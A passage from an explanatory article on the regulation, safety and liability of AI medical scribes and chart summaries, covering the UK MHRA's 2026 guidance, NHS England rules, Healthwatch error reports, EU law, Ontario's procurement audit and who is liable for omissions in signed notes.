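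The practical loss may be small for summaries. Alerts and risk scores are the usual examples of predictive tools, and a plain summary less clearly counted as one. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the requirement covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, so it could have excluded a scribe bought separately by a hospital. Hospitals can still demand the same information before they sign a contract, though a small clinic has less power to insist.

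### Britain's change of position

Britain reversed its policy on AI scribes within 15 months. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, issued guidance that treated scribes as medical devices if they summarized as well as transcribed, according to PharmiWeb. When it invited suppliers to join a national register of scribes that October, it required Class I medical device status, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*.

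On July 29, 2026, the MHRA decided that summarizing alone does not make a scribe a device. Its guidance works through nine examples. Software is not a device if it only does the following, and a clinician reviews the result:

- transcribes a consultation
- summarizes it
- organizes what was said into medication or problem lists
- matches stated conditions to clinical codes
- drafts a letter or discharge summary, including with information from the patient's record

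Software is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. A maker can't avoid this with a disclaimer. For example, a scribe with an optional "insights" button that suggests diagnoses is a device, even if an on-screen warning says the feature doesn't replace traditional diagnosis.

An ordinary summarizing scribe also becomes a medical device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning." The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because companies market them differently. The MHRA's approach does discourage companies from making unproven medical claims, but it doesn't affect how much a scribe leaves out.

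A hallucinated diagnosis doesn't make an AI scribe a medical device, because the maker didn't intend the scribe to produce it. The MHRA expects makers to reduce known risks such as hallucination through design before relying on warnings. However, its guidance doesn't set out how makers of scribes that aren't medical devices should meet safety requirements, and it refers users of those scribes to NHS England.

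The College fears that, without device status, responsibility for omissions and other errors will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object that the decision relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess.

The change removed less protection than it may seem. Outside certification starts at Class IIa, so Class I status never meant that an independent body had tested a scribe's accuracy. But device makers have a legal duty to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the regulator. That duty could help with omissions, which may be discovered only months later in another clinic.

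### The safety rules that remain in England

Scribes that aren't devices still have to meet the health service's safety standards. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires suppliers to document the safety of their products. Hospitals have to document the safety of how they use those products, with a list of hazards and a monitoring plan. The guidance tells them to collect and analyze their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

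Many hospitals don't comply with such standards. A study reported by BMJ Group found that, of 14,848 digital tools in use across the health service, 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. The 211 organizations surveyed averaged the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer each. The figures cover digital tools of all kinds and date from early 2025, so the rate for scribes could be better or worse.

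The MHRA and NHS England also wrote to hospital leaders on the day the new guidance was published. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), makes users responsible for reviewing and approving AI output before anyone relies on it for patient care. The two bodies ask hospital boards to consider automation bias, train staff, and check whether new features change a product's legal status. For example, a supplier could add a diagnosis feature to a scribe in a routine update.

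### What Healthwatch England found

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began studying AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. In August 2026, it warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 products were in use in England and that none counted as a medical device.

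Some of the products had presumably held Class I medical device status, because companies on the national register needed it before July. The MHRA's decision concerns what a product does, so a scribe that also suggests diagnoses would still be a device.

One patient read in a scribe's text that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination," meaning there was none. Another note included an instruction for the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

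Healthwatch warned that such errors may stay in the record if patients don't catch them. Patients are more likely to notice a drug they have never taken than an examination finding that a scribe left out. The cases came from people who had found an error, so they can't show how common errors are, and they probably underrepresent omissions.

Patients may not know there is a scribe's note to check. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes someone whose father expected to talk to another doctor, not to a device that took notes for his record. A public consultation had already called for national oversight of scribes, including accuracy checks, according to Digital Health News' *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026). Participants also wanted patients to be able to opt out.

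### The dispute over a discharge tool

The legal status of AI summaries has been uncertain. One example is a tool for summarizing hospital stays at Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital trust in London. The trust has used it since August 2025 to draft parts of discharge summaries from patients' records, and the health service planned to offer it nationally.

At a meeting in September 2025, an advisory group asked whether the tool was a medical device and warned that it could lose clinically relevant information. The project's staff replied that they were still discussing its classification with the MHRA and that several checks reduced the risk of losing information. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that the Royal College of GPs then called for an independent evaluation, with tests in high-pressure settings and full publication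 of the results. The British Medical Association had received assurances that a person would sign off each summary, but was still concerned about the speed of the rollout.

By late April 2026, the tool was a Class I device with NHS England as its manufacturer, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. Three months later, the MHRA's guidance gave software that drafts discharge summaries from patient records as an example of a product that is not a device. The guidance is about voice products, so it doesn't automatically change this tool's status, but it suggests that a company could now sell very similar software without registering it as a device.

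The doctors mainly want to know whether the summaries are at least as safe as the ones they would replace. The tool's legal classification can't show this, but the evaluation that the Royal College of GPs requested would, whichever classification applies.

### European Union rules

The EU's medical device rules, which also apply in Northern Ireland, depend on the manufacturer's intended purpose too. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, such as a tool that suggests diagnoses, is at least Class IIa, so it needs outside certification.

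It is less clear whether software that summarizes records is a medical device. Under EU guidance, software that only stores, transmits, searches or losslessly compresses data is not a device. Summarizing software does more than that, since no one could reconstruct Mrs. Pask's chart from her summary. But a device must also have a medical purpose, and a company that sells its scribe purely as a documentation aid can argue that the scribe has none.

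The EU's AI Act builds on these rules. An AI system that is a medical device and needs outside certification counts as high-risk, and its maker has to meet further requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. These requirements generally don't apply to a scribe that isn't a medical device. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. As adopted, it applied the requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

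### How Ontario chose its scribes

A buyer can require a test of accuracy where device law doesn't. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before it approved 20 suppliers for Ontario's doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows that the scribes made serious errors in the test and that the agency gave those errors little weight.

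Each company received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and submitted the notes its scribe produced. Medical evaluators then compared the notes with the recordings:

| Problem | Approved suppliers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Hallucinated information, such as "no masses found" | 9 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one note | 17 |
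| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |

In the audit, scribes from 17 of the 20 suppliers omitted details in at least one of the two test notes, the highest number in the table. The headline figure for incomplete notes is only 6, which makes omissions look like the rarest problem, because it counts only suppliers whose scribes missed details in both tests. These figures count suppliers rather than notes, so they aren't comparable with the error rates in other scribe audits.

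Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or about 4%. A presence in Ontario, such as local headquarters or partnerships, was worth 159 points, or 30%. Suppliers needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any one criterion.

A supplier that scored zero for accuracy could therefore still get 510 points and pass easily. A supplier with perfectly accurate notes but no local presence could get at most 371, so it would have needed every other available point to pass. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

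The results may overstate how well the products perform. The companies produced the notes themselves, unsupervised, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor found no evidence of cheating, but pointed out that a company could have run a recording through its product several times and submitted the best note.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight because it considered the combined weight of its mandatory and scored requirements appropriate. But the mandatory stage relied on companies' own statements that they met the requirements. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) that this reliance on unverified claims was a more important finding than the hallucinations.

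Defenders of the program point to newer products and human review. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools available up to the summer of 2025. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk says the errors were not news, because "every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes." CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that humans were still part of the process.

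Newer scribes may well make fewer errors, but this doesn't justify the scoring, which would give accuracy just as little weight in a test of today's products. The reply about review is also incomplete, because Ontario's doctors were supposed to check each note under guidelines, but the scribes did not have to include a step where doctors confirmed that they had done so. The auditor recommended adding one and cited England's Class I requirement as an example of better practice, but the MHRA abandoned that approach 11 weeks later.

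### Who is liable for a signed note

Suppose Mrs. Pask lives in England, and her doctor signs a scribe's note that leaves out her ibuprofen. A colleague who relies on the note doesn't tell her to stop taking the drug, and her ulcer bleeds again.

NHS England describes liability in such cases as "complex and largely uncharted," with few court decisions as guidance. If the patient brought a claim and no other party was clearly liable, the hospital trust or family practice could be held liable. These organizations have a duty of care to their patients that they can't pass on to a software company, although they can take legal action against the company afterward. That would be harder once the hospital had deleted the recording, which may be the best evidence of the company's error.

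In the United States, malpractice liability generally depends on whether a clinician provided the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have. A doctor who signs a note adopts its contents, so "the software wrote it" is a weak defense for an obvious mistake. An omission is harder to judge, because a careful colleague might have missed it too. If most doctors sign drafts after a quick read, a court could regard that as normal practice or decide that the whole profession is being careless.

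Contracts determine how much of the cost a supplier shares. The NHS letter tells hospitals to secure the right to monitor performance, audit the supplier and deal with new risks throughout the contract, including when the supplier updates its AI model. These rights would help a hospital discover that an update had made a scribe omit more medications. They don't by themselves oblige the supplier to pay for any resulting harm, so NHS England also recommends that contracts set out each party's liability.

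A supplier could reasonably refuse unlimited liability, since it can't control whether a doctor reads the draft. But a contract that makes the hospital responsible for finding every error gives the supplier little financial reason to reduce omissions. As a compromise, the supplier could guarantee a maximum rate of serious omissions, measured on a sample of the hospital's consultations, and pay a penalty if it exceeds that rate.

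Inspectors and accreditors can look at how hospitals use the tools. In England, the Care Quality Commission may check that staff have had training, that the hospital has introduced the technology safely, and that there is a way to report problems. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, covering governance, monitoring, training and the reporting of safety problems. Such checks can show whether a hospital has a system for finding errors, but a hospital could pass them without knowing how often its AI scribe leaves things out.

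### A duty without the means to fulfil it

There are good reasons to rely on the clinician. A doctor who held the consultation knows things no regulator or supplier could know, such as whether Mrs. Pask hesitated before answering. Doctors already take responsibility for notes that human scribes and trainees draft for them. If the software maker were responsible instead, doctors might have even less reason to read the drafts. Regulatory approval would also take time, and it would apply to one version of a product that its maker may update a month later.

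The objection is that the rules require doctors to review the note without ensuring that they can. Experiments show that clinicians miss many errors in AI drafts, and omissions leave nothing on the page to check. The doctor may have no recording, no time and no information about what the scribe tends to leave out. Nazem (2026), writing in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* for a British organization that defends doctors in legal cases, reports that doctors fear being held responsible for errors in AI output. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports that British clinicians have lacked support even to check whether a scribe was a registered device.

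The comparison with human scribes and trainees also has limits. A doctor who supervises a trainee learns what the trainee tends to forget and can ask about it, but may use an AI scribe for a year without learning that it regularly omits patients' reasons for stopping a drug.

A confirmation button, such as the one the Ontario auditor recommended, would do little about this. It might remind some doctors to read the draft, and it would record who accepted the note. But a doctor who overlooked the missing ibuprofen would press the button in good faith, and the record would make it easier to blame the doctor without helping anyone find the omission.

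Hospitals could make doctors' duty to check notes before signing more realistic by keeping recordings until someone has compared a sample of the signed notes against them. They could then tell doctors which kinds of information their scribe most often omits. A doctor who knows that the scribe tends to drop over-the-counter drugs can look for those in a few seconds. The hospital could also notice patterns across thousands of notes, which an individual doctor can't do.

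Chart summaries pose a further problem because usually nobody signs them. Britain's decision on scribes and Ontario's proposed button both depend on a clinician approving the text before it enters the record. A doctor who reads a chart summary before a visit just acts on it, and the summary may not be saved in the chart. If Mrs. Pask's doctor restarts her aspirin because of "History of TIA. Not on aspirin," the record will show the prescription but perhaps not the summary that prompted it. Unless the hospital has kept a copy, an investigator could not tell that the software had left out the gastroenterologist's decision.
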